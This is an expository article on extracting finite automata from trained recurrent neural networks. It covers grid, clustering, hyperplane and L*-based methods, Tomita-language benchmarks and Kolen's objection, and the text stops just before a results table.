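# Extracting finite automata from recurrent neural networks and testing whether they split into independent parts

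## Recurrent networks as state machines

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. A finite automaton is an older and simpler device that also reads sequences. It has a fixed list of states, moves between them as symbols arrive, and gives an answer that depends only on the state it has reached. Stephen Kleene and Marvin Minsky worked on finite automata in the 1950s partly as models of early neural networks. Extraction takes a trained RNN, whose rules are implicit in its weights, and builds a finite automaton that reproduces what the network does.

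Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, suggest extracting such automata to explain decisions, debug faulty inputs, test theories of syntax, or see how a network's strategy changes by comparing automata from different stages of training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, point to credit scoring and medical diagnosis, where someone may have to validate a model before using it. All these uses depend on knowing which automaton the network implements. One can then also ask whether that automaton splits into parts that evolve separately. A few small independent machines might be easy to follow even when the single automaton with the same behaviour has thousands of states and is unreadable.

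### Two definitions with the same shape

An RNN has a hidden state h, which is a vector of d real numbers. The network consists of a starting vector for h, an update rule h' = f(h, x), where x is the next input symbol, and a readout y = g(h). Training fixes f and g, and after that only h changes as the network reads. In the simple network that Merrill and Tsilivis use, the update is h' = tanh(Uh + Vx), where U and V are matrices of learned weights, x is a vector representing the symbol, and tanh maps each coordinate to between −1 and 1. The readout is yes or no, depending on the sign of a weighted sum of the coordinates of h. The second-order networks common in early extraction work use a different f, which multiplies hidden units by input units, so that each symbol in effect has its own weight matrix. In every design, each symbol defines a map from the hidden space to itself, and reading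 a string applies these maps in order.

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) consists of a finite set Q of states, a finite alphabet Σ, a transition function δ that assigns one next state to each state and symbol, a start state, and a set F of accepting states. The machine begins in the start state, applies δ to each symbol of the string in turn, and accepts the string if it ends in a state in F. The set of strings it accepts is its language, and the languages that DFAs can recognise are the regular languages. Many DFAs include what Wang and colleagues call a garbage state, a non-accepting state whose transitions all lead back to itself. The machine enters this state once no continuation of the string could be accepted.

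A Moore machine assigns each state one output from a fixed set. A DFA is the special case with two outputs, yes and no, where only the output after the last symbol counts.

The formulas for an RNN and a Moore machine have the same form, with an update that depends on the current state and symbol and an output that depends on the state. *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Tiňo, Horne and colleagues, 1995) therefore treats the network as a state machine with uncountably many states, one for each possible hidden vector. Extraction then means finding a finite machine inside this infinite one.

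An RNN may have no equivalent DFA. With unlimited precision and computing time, some RNNs can simulate any Turing machine, and so can recognise languages that no DFA can. Merrill and Tsilivis argue that this result has little bearing on networks that people actually train. When the weights of a tanh network grow large, its units saturate, so each one is close to −1 or +1. In the limit, d units have at most 2^d possible hidden vectors, and the update rule acts on those vectors as a DFA transition function. The argument is weaker for long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a more elaborate type of RNN. LSTMs can count without a fixed limit, so a finite automaton may only approximate what they do.

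### When two strings lead to the same state

Different DFAs can recognise the same language, so referring to "the automaton that a network implements" requires a standard form. This form comes from a criterion that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957. For a language L, a continuation w distinguishes two strings u and v if exactly one of uw and vw belongs to L. If no continuation distinguishes them, u and v are equivalent.

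The Myhill–Nerode theorem states that L is regular exactly when this relation sorts all strings into finitely many classes. These classes are then the states of a finite automaton that recognizes L. The start state is the class of the empty string, the accepting states are the classes whose strings belong to L, and symbol x moves the automaton from the class of u to the class of ux. This move is the same for any two strings u and v in a class, because if a continuation w distinguished ux from vx, then xw would distinguish u from v.

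No DFA for L can have fewer states than there are classes. If two inequivalent strings reached the same state, the DFA would accept both or reject both after any continuation, but some continuation gives a string in L for only one of them. A DFA with exactly as many states as classes therefore has one state per class, and the classes determine its transitions. So every regular language has a unique minimal DFA, up to the names of the states. The same reasoning applies to Moore machines, with outputs in place of acceptance and rejection.

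Tiňo and colleagues count two hidden vectors as equivalent if the network, started from either, produces the same outputs on every input string. When a network exactly mimics a minimal machine in which every state is reachable, the equivalence classes of the hidden vectors the network can reach correspond one to one with the machine's states. A single automaton state may therefore represent a whole region of hidden space.

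### The Tomita languages

Most extraction studies test their methods on seven small regular languages over the alphabet {0, 1}. *Dynamic Construction of Finite Automata from Examples Using Hill-Climbing* (Tomita, 1982) introduced them to study how a program could learn automata from positive and negative examples. Wang and colleagues explain that these languages are useful because the correct DFA is known in advance, so a researcher can check an extracted machine against it. The state counts below are for the minimal machines, including garbage states, and come from *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers* (Blair and Pollack, 1995).

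| No. | Strings in the language | States in the minimal DFA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1s only | 2 |
| 2 | 10 repeated any number of times | 3 |
| 3 | no run of 1s of odd length comes directly before a run of 0s of odd length | 5 |
| 4 | no 000 anywhere | 4 |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 |
| 6 | the numbers of 0s and 1s differ by a multiple of 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, where any run may be empty | 5 |

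The minimal DFA for language 4 tracks how many 0s the string ends in. It has three accepting states, for zero, one or two trailing 0s, and a garbage state. From an accepting state, a 0 moves the machine to the next state and a 1 returns it to the state for zero. A third consecutive 0 moves it to the garbage state, which it never leaves.

Language 5 gives a different kind of machine, in which any string can be extended to one the machine accepts. With the symbols renamed a and b, its four states track whether it has read an even or odd number of each. In the table, E stands for even and O for odd, with the parity of the a's first.

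| State | Next state on a | Next state on b |
|---|---|---|
| EE (start) | OE | EO |
| OE | EE | OO |
| EO | OO | EE |
| OO | EO | OE |

For Tomita's language, only EE is an accepting state. All four states are necessary because the empty continuation leads to acceptance only from EE, a only from OE, and b only from EO. The same transition table could also be used for a Moore machine that outputs both parities at every step.

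This two-parity machine is also an example of an automaton that splits into independent parts. One part is a two-state machine that flips on a and ignores b, and the other is a two-state machine that flips on b and ignores a. When both run on the same string, their two states together give the state of the four-state machine at every step, and neither machine's next state depends on the other's state. Splitting doesn't reduce the number of table entries at this size, since the full table has eight and the two small ones have four each. With ten letters and ten parities, however, the full machine has 1,024 states and 10,240 table entries, while ten separate machines need only 200 entries in total.

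A split shortens the transition table and also makes the network easier to understand. Someone who wants to know how the network handles the symbol *a* can study only one part, and an error in one part cannot spread to another. Algebra from the 1960s provides a test for such splits. The test uses closed partitions, which group the states so that, for every symbol, states in the same group move to states that also share a group.

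Whether there is anything to split depends on which strings the machine must accept. If both EE and OO accept, the language is all strings of even length, and its minimal DFA has two states and tracks neither count separately. A network trained on that task could still keep both parities in its hidden state, since trained networks often have redundant states, but no one could tell from its yes-or-no outputs.

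### What noise forces on a network

None of this guarantees that a trained network contains anything like the states of a minimal DFA. Casey (1996) proved in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* that an RNN that robustly performs a finite-state computation must organise its hidden space to mimic the states of the minimal machine for that computation.

As Tiňo and colleagues describe Casey's setting, "robustly" means that the network still gives the correct answer under a small amount of noise, such as the round-off error of a digital computer. The definition considers every path the hidden state could take when the noise is smaller than some fixed ε. The vectors that count as "accept" and those that count as "reject" form closed regions, and every noisy path must end in the correct one.

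A recurrent network with a bounded hidden space can have only finitely many automaton states if it must answer correctly despite noise. Suppose that noise can shift the hidden state by up to ε at each step. Let u and v be strings that lead, without noise, to hidden vectors at most ε apart. After u, noise could move the hidden state to the vector for v, and the network would then answer every continuation as it would after v. Those answers must also be correct for u, so the two strings are equivalent, meaning that every continuation has the same correct answer after either one. Inequivalent strings must therefore lead to vectors more than ε apart, and a bounded hidden space has room for only finitely many such vectors. For example, a single unit with values between −1 and 1 and noise of up to 0.1 can support at most 20 states.

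The textbook section *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* (DTRNN stands for discrete-time recurrent neural network) describes how each state q of the DFA corresponds to a region of hidden space. The regions are closed, do not overlap, and have non-empty interiors. When the network reads a symbol x, every vector in the region for q must move to the region for δ(q, x). The starting vector lies in the region for the start state, and the readout gives the right answer for every vector in each region. Some hidden vectors may belong to no region.

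Without noise, the regions could be fragile. Tiňo and colleagues show that the set of vectors equivalent to a given state is an intersection of infinitely many open sets, so it need not be open. If it is not open, some vector in it has inequivalent vectors arbitrarily close by, and a disturbance, however small, can make the network fail.

Casey also described how the hidden state moves within the regions. If a symbol leaves a state of the minimal DFA unchanged, repeating that symbol must draw the hidden state towards an attractor, a set of vectors on which nearby paths converge. Tiňo and colleagues observed this in a network with two recurrent units that had learned a three-state machine. Each loop they examined had an attracting point inside the matching region, and a cycle between two states appeared as an orbit that alternated between two regions.

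A corollary in the original paper stated that noisy RNNs of finite dimension can carry out only finite-state computations. In *Correction to Proof*, Casey (1998) acknowledged that the corollary's proof was technically incorrect, restated the underlying theorem in a more general form, and proved the corollary again.

The theorem does not determine how the regions are arranged. A network for the two-parity machine needs four regions, which could lie at the corners of a square, with one coordinate for each parity, or in principle along a line. The automaton splits in both cases, but this does not establish that the network's own update rule splits too.

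### What finite training data leave open

Casey showed that if a network robustly computes a regular language, its hidden space has the right structure. This does not imply that training on examples of a regular language will produce such a network, because any finite set of examples is consistent with infinitely many languages, some regular and some not.

Blair and Pollack found that small networks often learn non-regular languages. They trained networks with two hidden units and 17 adjustable parameters on Tomita's original data, which contain between 15 and 24 non-empty strings per language. All seven networks learned to classify their training strings. To see what each network had learned, Blair and Pollack approximated its dynamics on a 200 × 200 grid and a 500 × 500 grid, then compared the sizes of the largest resulting automata. If a network implements a DFA, the size should be stable.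 For language 2, whose minimal DFA has three states, the size rose from 341 to 881. The networks for languages 2, 3 and 7 still appeared non-regular after 10,000 passes through the data. Blair and Pollack stress that the grid test provides strong evidence but not proof.

The change to regular behaviour can be abrupt. After 371 passes, the network for language 4 had learned its training strings, but the analysis at the finer resolution produced automata of up to 2,564 states. After one more pass, the same analysis produced the correct four-state DFA, although the weights had moved by a distance of only 0.004.

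Richer training data probably helps. Merrill and Tsilivis trained larger networks on 100,000 strings of length 100 for each Tomita language, and all of them reached perfect accuracy on a test set of longer strings. But no finite test covers every length, and a network can drift out of its regions on long enough strings. Tiňo and colleagues studied this failure by repeatedly feeding a network the same symbol. Regions that at first behaved like a state with a loop gradually stopped doing so. They note that one can sometimes extract the correct automaton even from a network that fails this way.

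## Dividing up the hidden space of networks trained on Tomita languages

If a trained network keeps each automaton state in its own region of hidden space, one can look for the automaton by dividing the space into pieces and recording how the network moves between them. C. Lee Giles and colleagues introduced this approach in 1991 and 1992. Watrous and Kuhn, in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, extracted automata from the same type of network at about the same time. Later researchers changed most of the details but still collected hidden vectors, grouped them, drew transitions between the groups, and minimised the resulting machine.

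### A grid on the hidden space

The early studies used second-order networks. If the network has N hidden units and one input unit x_k for each symbol, the update for hidden unit i is

h_i' = g(Σ_jk W_ijk h_j x_k),

where g(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. When the network reads symbol k, x_k is 1 and the other input units are 0, so the sum reduces to Σ_j W_ijk h_j, with a separate N × N weight matrix for each symbol. One hidden unit also serves as the answer. Training pushes it towards 1 at the end of a string in the language and towards 0 at the end of any other string.

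Giles and colleagues divided the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals, a step called quantisation. This cuts the hidden space into a grid of cells, and each cell the network visits becomes a state. With q = 2, for example, the vector (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) falls in the cell (1, 0, 0).

1. Take the cell that contains the starting vector as the start state.
2. From that vector, feed the network each symbol in turn, note the cell where each new vector falls, and draw the transition.
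3. If a cell is new, keep the vector that first reached it and repeat step 2 from there. Stop when no new cells appear.
4. Mark a state as accepting if the answer unit is above 0.5 for its vector.
5. Minimise the DFA by merging states that no continuation distinguishes.

A network with two hidden units can track whether a string has an even number of 1s. It starts at (1, 0). On a 0, the update is h_1' = g(1.5(h_1 − h_2)) and h_2' = g(1.5(h_2 − h_1)), and on a 1 the two formulas swap. The first unit is the answer unit, and a value above 0.5 means "even". With q = 2, the starting vector lies in the cell (1, 0). A 0 moves the network to (0.82, 0.18), which is in the same cell, and a 1 moves it to (0.18, 0.82), in the cell (0, 1). From there a 0 leads to (0.28, 0.72) and a 1 to (0.72, 0.28), so the search finds no more cells. The result is the correct two-state DFA, in which a 0 keeps the current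 state and a 1 switches it.

The number of possible cells is q^N, which grows quickly.

| Hidden units | q = 2 | q = 3 | q = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 27 | 125 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 | 9,765,625 |
| 30 | 1.1 × 10^9 | 2.1 × 10^14 | 9.3 × 10^20 |

The search creates only the cells that the network visits, and a network with saturated units visits few of them. But a region of hidden space that straddles the midpoint of m units can span as many as 2^m cells, even at q = 2. Minimisation can merge these cells if their transitions agree, but only after the search has visited them.

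The experimenter also has to choose q. If q is too small, a cell may contain vectors that belong to different automaton states. A simple rule is to increase q from 2 and stop at the first value whose minimised DFA classifies every training string correctly. This rule favours a small DFA among the many that fit the training set.

In 1996 Christian Omlin and Giles tested quantisation on networks trained with strings from DFAs they already knew. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud review this work in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning* (October 2025). They report that Omlin and Giles could recover a minimal DFA by treating each group of similar vectors as one state, but had to fix the quantisation level in advance.

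### Clusters in place of cells

Clustering groups the hidden vectors that a network produces, so it needs no grid. The most common method is k-means, which several groups applied to RNNs from 1993 onwards. It starts with K points as cluster centres, assigns each hidden vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Other researchers used hierarchical clustering or self-organising maps.

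Wang and colleagues used k-means in their 2017 evaluation. For each cluster and symbol, they counted how often the network moved to each cluster, kept only the most frequent move, and minimised the resulting automaton. Keeping only one move always makes the automaton deterministic, even when the network's moves between clusters are inconsistent.

K must be at least the number of states in the correct DFA. Suppose two states lead to different next states on the same symbol. If k-means puts both in one cluster, that cluster will appear to have two next states on that symbol, and the vote will discard one. A K that is too large does less harm, because the extra clusters mostly collect outliers and minimisation can merge them with others.

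Wang and colleagues trained ten second-order networks on each Tomita language, using strings of 3 to 15 symbols and a different random starting vector for each network. They then extracted a DFA from each network with every K from 3 to 15, for a total of 130 extractions per language. They counted an extraction as successful if the DFA classified every test string correctly. The success rate was 100% for language 1, 50% for language 3, and 75% on average.

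Many of the failures came from small values of K. The training data contained no strings shorter than three symbols, and the extracted DFAs needed extra states to reproduce this limit. The DFA for language 3 had six states instead of five, but 30 of the 130 extractions used fewer than six clusters. The success rate therefore depends partly on the range of K the experimenters chose. Extraction from larger networks also worked over a wider range of K, which suggests that their hidden vectors formed better-separated groups.

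The type of network matters too. *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) repeated the 130 extractions on several designs with roughly equal numbers of weights. These included second-order networks, LSTMs, and gated recurrent units (GRUs, a simpler relative of the LSTM). They also included Elman networks, a simple design that adds its input and hidden terms, and multiplicative-integration networks, which multiply those two terms and so approximate a second-order network.

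All the networks classified their training strings perfectly, but on languages 5 and 6 only the second-order and multiplicative-integration networks yielded any correct DFAs. For language 2, the DFAs extracted from Elman networks were close to 100% accurate, although only about 10% of them were exactly correct.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the gates in LSTMs and GRUs may recognise automaton states that do not occupy separate places in hidden space, so a method based on distance cannot find them. The failures on LSTMs may also arise because an LSTM carries a second vector, its memory cell, from step to step. A clustering method that ignores the memory cell may group together hidden vectors that lead to different later behaviour. This cannot explain the failures on GRUs, which have no separate memory cell.

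### When the automaton outperforms the network

In some cases the extracted DFA was more accurate than the network it came from. Wang and colleagues tested both on 100,000 random strings of length 200, far longer than any training string. After 10 passes through the training data, a network for language 3 was 99% accurate on short strings but only 9% accurate on the long ones, while its DFA was 100% accurate. After 40 passes, a network for language 4 was perfect on short strings and less than 1% accurate on long ones, and again its DFA made no errors. (Their table labels these figures as errors, but the discussion treats them as accuracies.)

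The two-unit parity network shows how this can happen. The difference between its units shrinks with each symbol it reads, from 1 to about 0.04 after ten symbols and less than 0.00001 after 40. In exact arithmetic the larger unit still gives the right answer, but a tiny amount of noise can reverse that answer. The extracted DFA has two states and no such difference to shrink, so it works for strings of any length.

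Some of the advantage comes from the test strings. Fewer than one in ten million random strings of length 200 avoid 000, so a machine that rejected everything would have scored almost 100% on language 4. The network scored less than 1%, so it accepted nearly every string it should have rejected.

The same caution applies to two small networks, with nine hidden units each, that Wang and colleagues trained on languages 3 and 4. Both networks were perfect on short strings, but the DFAs extracted from them were wrong and scored 93% and 98%. On strings of 20 to 200 symbols, the networks became less accurate and the incorrect DFAs more accurate. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the growing share of strings outside the language, most of which the incorrect DFAs also reject. For languages 5 and 6, which have a more even balance of positive and negative strings, extraction produced the correct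 DFA only once the network was perfect.

An automaton that outperforms its network describes that network badly. Fidelity is the share of strings on which the two agree. For the language 4 network after 40 passes, the DFA described the language correctly, but its fidelity on long strings was about 1%, so it described the network only on short strings.

### Kolen's objection

In *Fool's Gold* (1993), Kolen argued that these methods can find a finite machine where there is none. Grids and clusters group hidden vectors by distance, but nearby vectors may not lead to the same outputs on every future input. In some systems, nearby vectors move apart exponentially while staying within a bounded space. This sensitivity to initial conditions is one of the marks of chaos.

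Kolen started a network of three hidden units from 1,000 vectors that all lay within a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step some of them gave a different output from the rest, and after 50 steps they had spread over the whole region in which the network's state moves. However small the cells, vectors from one cell eventually end up in different cells on the same input, so a deterministic network looks like a nondeterministic machine.

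One of Kolen's examples can be calculated by hand. It starts with a single number x between 0 and 1, and each step doubles x and drops the whole-number part. This could represent a network that keeps reading the same symbol. The output is A if x is below 0.5 and B otherwise. The table shows x for two starting values that differ by 0.001.

| Step | x from 0.200 | Output | x from 0.201 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
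| 0 | 0.200 | A | 0.201 | A |
| 1 | 0.400 | A | 0.402 | A |
| 2 | 0.800 | B | 0.804 | B |
| 3 | 0.600 | B | 0.608 | B |
| 4 | 0.200 | A | 0.216 | A |
| 5 | 0.400 | A | 0.432 | A |
| 6 | 0.800 | B | 0.864 | B |
| 7 | 0.600 | B | 0.728 | B |
| 8 | 0.200 | A | 0.456 | A |
| 9 | 0.400 | A | 0.912 | B |

Suppose a researcher observes only the run from 0.200 and divides the range into four equal cells. The run visits the first, second, fourth and third cells in that order, then returns to the first. In this run each cell is always followed by the same cell, so the researcher would extract a four-state machine that repeats AABB forever and would see no sign of a mistake. For a run that starts at 0.201, in the same cell, the machine predicts the first nine outputs correctly and gets the tenth wrong.

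No finite machine reproduces this system. If A stands for 0 and B for 1, the outputs are the binary digits of the starting number, so any two different starting numbers eventually give different outputs. A finer grid does not help, because even with 1,000 cells, the numbers in each cell move to two different cells, and a vote would arbitrarily discard one of them.

Kolen's other objection was that the choice of measurement can determine what kind of machine a researcher finds. He imagined many points that move around circles at different constant speeds, and an observer who records at regular intervals whether each point is on the left or the right. The recorded sequences form a context-free language, which no DFA can recognise. If the observer uses three regions instead of two, the same motion produces a context-sensitive language, which is more complex.

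The main reply to Kolen's chaos argument relies on noise. Casey proved that a network that computes a regular language robustly under noise must have regions that match the states of the minimal DFA. The doubling rule cannot be robust, because a disturbance of 0.001 changes an output nine steps later. The parity network becomes robust if its weights are 3 instead of 1.5. Its hidden state then settles near (0.93, 0.07) for "even" and (0.07, 0.93) for "odd", and small disturbances die away.

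Wang and colleagues also reply with an experiment. For each language, they trained a new network from each of ten random starting vectors, and they concluded that extraction is insensitive to initial conditions as long as K is large enough. This shows that extraction is fairly stable across training runs, but Kolen's argument is about nearby vectors within a single trained network. Testing it directly would require disturbing the hidden state after training.

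The reply from noise applies only to networks that compute a regular language robustly, and Blair and Pollack's results show that training does not guarantee this. *Representation Beyond Finite States*, by Wiles, Blair and Bodén, describes networks that learn to predict context-free and context-sensitive languages, which a DFA can match only up to some length. Even in a robust network, the hidden state could move erratically within a region. Cells smaller than the region would then have inconsistent transitions, even though the network's answers were reliable.

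How much this matters depends on the purpose of the extraction. Someone who wants to understand the network has to take its dynamics into account. Kolen accepted that someone who uses a network only to design a finite machine can ignore its dynamics, since they will throw the network away afterwards.

### Cutting only where two vectors conflict

Grid methods fix their cuts before examining the network, and k-means needs K in advance. Wickramasinghe and colleagues avoid both requirements by starting with the whole hidden space as a single cell and dividing it only when they find a conflict. They learn the final DFA through a separate procedure that queries the network, and use the cells to check that DFA for errors.

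A conflict arises when two strings lead to the same cell but must reach different automaton states. The method then separates their hidden vectors, h_1 and h_2, with a hyperplane that passes through the midpoint m = (h_1 + h_2)/2 at a right angle to the line between them. This hyperplane consists of the points x for which (h_2 − h_1)·(x − m) = 0. In the parity network, the vectors (0.82, 0.18) and (0.18, 0.82) have their midpoint at (0.5, 0.5), and the cut is the diagonal line along which the two units have equal values.

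Each cut adds only one cell. Wickramasinghe and colleagues used LSTMs and GRUs with 16 hidden units, for which a grid with q = 2 would have 65,536 possible cells. Their method needed between 2 and 17 cells. Starting from a few k-means clusters gave similar results.

They tested 27 regular languages, including the seven Tomita languages, and stopped each extraction after ten seconds. The DFA agreed with the network on every test string for 25 of the 27 LSTMs and 23 of the 27 GRUs. The worst result was for an LSTM trained to accept strings whose fifth symbol from the end is 1. A DFA for this language needs 32 states to track the last five symbols. When time ran out, the extracted DFA had 28 states and agreed with the network on 68% of strings.

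The result for Tomita's language 5 shows why fidelity and accuracy should be measured separately. The extracted DFA had four states, like the correct one, and agreed with the LSTM on every test string. But the DFA and the LSTM were both only 83% accurate, and only half of the strings they accepted belonged to the language. Accepting every string of even length, including those with odd numbers of both 0s and 1s, would give the same figures. The DFA cannot be doing exactly that, since it would then need only two states, but the LSTM had probably learned little more than the parity of the length. One could have concluded from the fidelity and number of states alone that the LSTM tracked the parity of the 0s and of the 1s.

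### Training a network for extraction

All these methods work on an already trained network. An alternative is to train the network so that its hidden vectors are easier to group. Kolen describes two early attempts at this. One replaced the smooth update with a step function, which forces hidden vectors into the corners of the space, and the other built clustering into the training. He questioned the step-function approach because efficient algorithms for learning regular languages already existed.

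Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) apply the idea to real linguistic data in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*. A finite-state transducer is like a DFA, except that each transition also writes output, so the machine turns one string into another. Their tasks were inflecting words (such as "run" to "runs"), converting spelling to pronunciation, and modernising historical spellings. They want accurate transducers that can replace neural networks where computing power is scarce, and they judge them by accuracy on unseen words. In Kolen's terms, this is the case where one can discard the network.

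They first align the symbols of each input string with those of its output, then train an Elman network. At every position, the network predicts the next output symbol from its hidden state and the next input symbol. In earlier work the network usually gave one yes-or-no answer per string, so training provided no direct information about the intermediate hidden states. The new objective provides this information at each step, in the form a transducer needs.

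They also add a penalty on the spectral norm of the weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. A small norm keeps nearby hidden vectors close together, which counteracts the divergence Kolen described. Ginn and colleagues report that the penalty made extraction more robust. But too strong a penalty could erase information. The parity network needs weights above 2 to keep "even" and "odd" apart, and with smaller weights it gradually loses this distinction.

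After training, they collect hidden vectors from the training strings and from additional artificial strings, and group them with k-means. For each cluster and symbol, they keep the most common transition. If two conflicting transitions are both frequent, they train a classifier to split the cluster, so the initial number of clusters, K, need not be exactly right. They then minimise the transducer.

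The method did best on inflection. On 21 of the 22 languages for which Ginn and colleagues give results, it beat both versions of OSTIA, a standard algorithm that learns transducers directly from examples. It matched hand-written transducers for Cebuano and Tajik, but for Tagalog it reached 38% accuracy, while the hand-written transducer reached 78%. Accuracy on pronunciation ranged from 6% for Korean to 60% for Romanian. A network that reads from left to right cannot determine how to pronounce the "c" in "cat" or "cent" until it has read the next letter. On historical spelling, the method came first for four of seven languages.

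Ginn and colleagues compared the new training objective with two alternatives, including yes-or-no classification, on a few datasets and found no clear trend, so it is unclear how much the objective contributed. Removing the artificial strings had a more visible effect, lowering accuracy by up to 8 percentage points on the inflection and pronunciation datasets they examined. Using an Elman network may also have limited the method, since Elman networks gave the lowest success rates on most Tomita languages in the 2018 comparison. The extracted transducers are also much larger than necessary. The one for Cebuano has 280 states, while the handwritten version reaches the same accuracy with 30.

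## Querying a network with the L* algorithm

Grid and clustering methods group hidden vectors into sets that behave like automaton states. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, instead learns a DFA for an unknown regular language from the answers to queries about strings, and a trained network can supply those answers.

### How L* builds a DFA

L* requires a teacher that can answer two kinds of query. For a membership query, the teacher reports whether a given string belongs to the language. For an equivalence query, the teacher receives a complete DFA and reports whether it is correct. If the DFA is wrong, the teacher must also supply a counterexample, a string that the DFA misclassifies.

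The algorithm keeps the membership answers in an observation table, with a row for each prefix and a column for each continuation. The entry is 1 if the prefix followed by the continuation belongs to the language, and 0 otherwise. Prefixes with different rows must lead to different states, because some continuation distinguishes them in the Myhill–Nerode sense. L* treats prefixes with equal rows as leading to the same state until further answers distinguish them.

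The table contains a set of chosen prefixes and all their extensions by one symbol. L* proposes a DFA only when the table has two properties:

- The table is closed if the row of every extension also appears among the chosen prefixes. If a row is missing, some transition leads to a state that the table lacks, and L* adds that extension to the chosen prefixes.
- The table is consistent if any two chosen prefixes with equal rows still have equal rows after the same symbol is added to both. If a continuation w separates ux from vx, then xw separates u from v, and L* adds xw as a new column.

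The distinct rows then become the states of the conjectured DFA, just as the Myhill–Nerode classes become the states of the minimal DFA. A state is accepting if its row has a 1 under the empty continuation.

For example, suppose the target language is the set of strings over {0, 1} with an even number of 1s. L* starts with the empty string as its only chosen prefix and its only continuation. It queries whether the empty string, 0 and 1 are in the language, and gets the answers yes, yes and no. The row for 1 doesn't match the row for any chosen prefix, so L* adds 1 to the chosen prefixes and queries 10 and 11.

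| Prefix | Role | Empty continuation |
|---|---|---|
| empty | chosen | 1 |
| 1 | chosen | 0 |
| 0 | extension | 1 |
| 10 | extension | 0 |
| 11 | extension | 1 |

The table is now closed, and it is consistent because the two chosen prefixes have different rows. The conjecture has an "even" state and an "odd" state, like the DFA that the grid method extracted from the two-unit parity network. The conjecture is correct, so L* finishes after five membership queries and one equivalence query.

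L* needs more steps to learn the two-parity language, which requires an even number of a's and an even number of b's. The first closed table again has two distinct rows, and the resulting DFA wrongly rejects bb. L* adds this counterexample and all its prefixes to the chosen prefixes. Now a and b have equal rows, but aa belongs to the language and ba does not, so L* adds a as a column. The next conjecture has three states and wrongly accepts abb. L* adds the prefixes of abb. Now ab and b have equal rows, but bb belongs to the language and abb does not, so L* adds b as a column and finds four distinct rows.

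| Prefix | Empty continuation | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ab | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are the states EE, OE, EO and OO of the two-parity machine, and the third conjecture is correct. Every counterexample adds at least one state, and no conjecture has more states than the minimal DFA. L* therefore makes at most n conjectures for a language whose minimal DFA has n states. Its running time is polynomial in n, the size of the alphabet and the length of the longest counterexample.

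### A network as the teacher

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) applied L* to trained RNNs. Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network on the string. Equivalence queries are hard because the network has no finite list of states to compare with the conjectured automaton. Testing random strings can take a long time to reveal a difference if the network and the automaton disagree only on rare strings.

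They solve this by comparing the conjecture with a second approximation of the network, a DFA defined by partitioning the hidden space into cells, as in the grid method. The partition starts as a single cell, as in the later hyperplane method, and changes only when it causes a conflict.

The algorithm explores the machine built from cells and the conjectured DFA in parallel, reading the same strings in both, and records which DFA states it reaches alongside each cell. The conjectured DFA is minimal, so if the two machines are equivalent, each cell must match exactly one DFA state. Several cells may match the same state, because the machine built from cells need not be minimal.

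The simplest conflict occurs when the exploration reaches a string that the network and the conjecture classify differently. L* uses this string as a counterexample to revise the conjecture.

A different conflict arises when strings u and v lead to the same cell but to different states of the conjecture. Those states are inequivalent, so some continuation w leads to acceptance from only one of them. The algorithm runs the network on uw and vw to check whether it classifies them differently.

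1. The network disagrees with the conjecture on at least one of these strings. The conjecture is wrong, and that string goes to L* as a counterexample.
2. The network agrees with the conjecture on both. Its answers after u and v then differ, so their hidden vectors should not share a cell. The algorithm splits the cell and resumes the comparison.

As an example of the first outcome, suppose a network tracks two parities and L* has conjectured its first DFA, which has two states. This DFA rejects b and accepts ba. If both strings lead to the same cell, the empty continuation serves as w. The network rejects both strings, so the DFA is wrong about ba.

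The two-unit parity network illustrates the second outcome. Suppose L* has found the correct DFA while the partition is still a single cell. The starting vector (1, 0) matches the DFA state "even". Reading a 1 moves the network to (0.18, 0.82), which lies in the same cell but matches "odd". The network accepts the empty string and rejects 1, as the DFA does, so the algorithm must split the cell. With a boundary midway between the two vectors, the cells match the two states and the algorithm accepts the DFA.

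To split a cell, Weiss and colleagues fit a support vector machine, a classifier that places a boundary as far as possible from the vectors on either side. The boundary can curve, unlike the flat cuts of the hyperplane method.

Every counterexample is a string on which the network and the conjecture disagree, so a bad partition never adds spurious states to the extracted DFA. But the algorithm can accept a wrong DFA if the partition is too coarse to reveal the error. Weiss and colleagues therefore make the first split much larger, usually along ten dimensions at once, which gives up to 1,024 cells. They also check a few known or random strings before accepting a conjecture.

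### Speed and fidelity

In the 2018 experiments, Weiss and colleagues trained a two-layer GRU with a hidden size of 100 on each of the seven Tomita languages. Their method extracted the correct DFA from each network in under two seconds. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, k-means had produced no correct DFAs from GRUs trained on languages 5 and 6. The two studies used different networks and training data, but the result from Weiss and colleagues shows that GRUs can learn these two languages in a way that allows the correct DFA to be extracted.

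In *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples (extended version)*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022) tested the method on new networks trained on harder languages. They generated 30 random minimal DFAs with five or ten states and alphabets of three or five symbols. For each DFA they trained three LSTMs and three GRUs, all with two layers and hidden sizes of 50, 100 or 500, making 180 networks in total. They limited each extraction to 30 seconds, after which the method returned its latest conjecture.

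They compared L* with k-means on the same networks. For k-means, they tried seven values of K between 1 and 31 and kept the DFA that agreed best with the network on test strings. The table gives averages for the languages with ten states and three symbols, with fidelity measured on random strings of 1,000 symbols.

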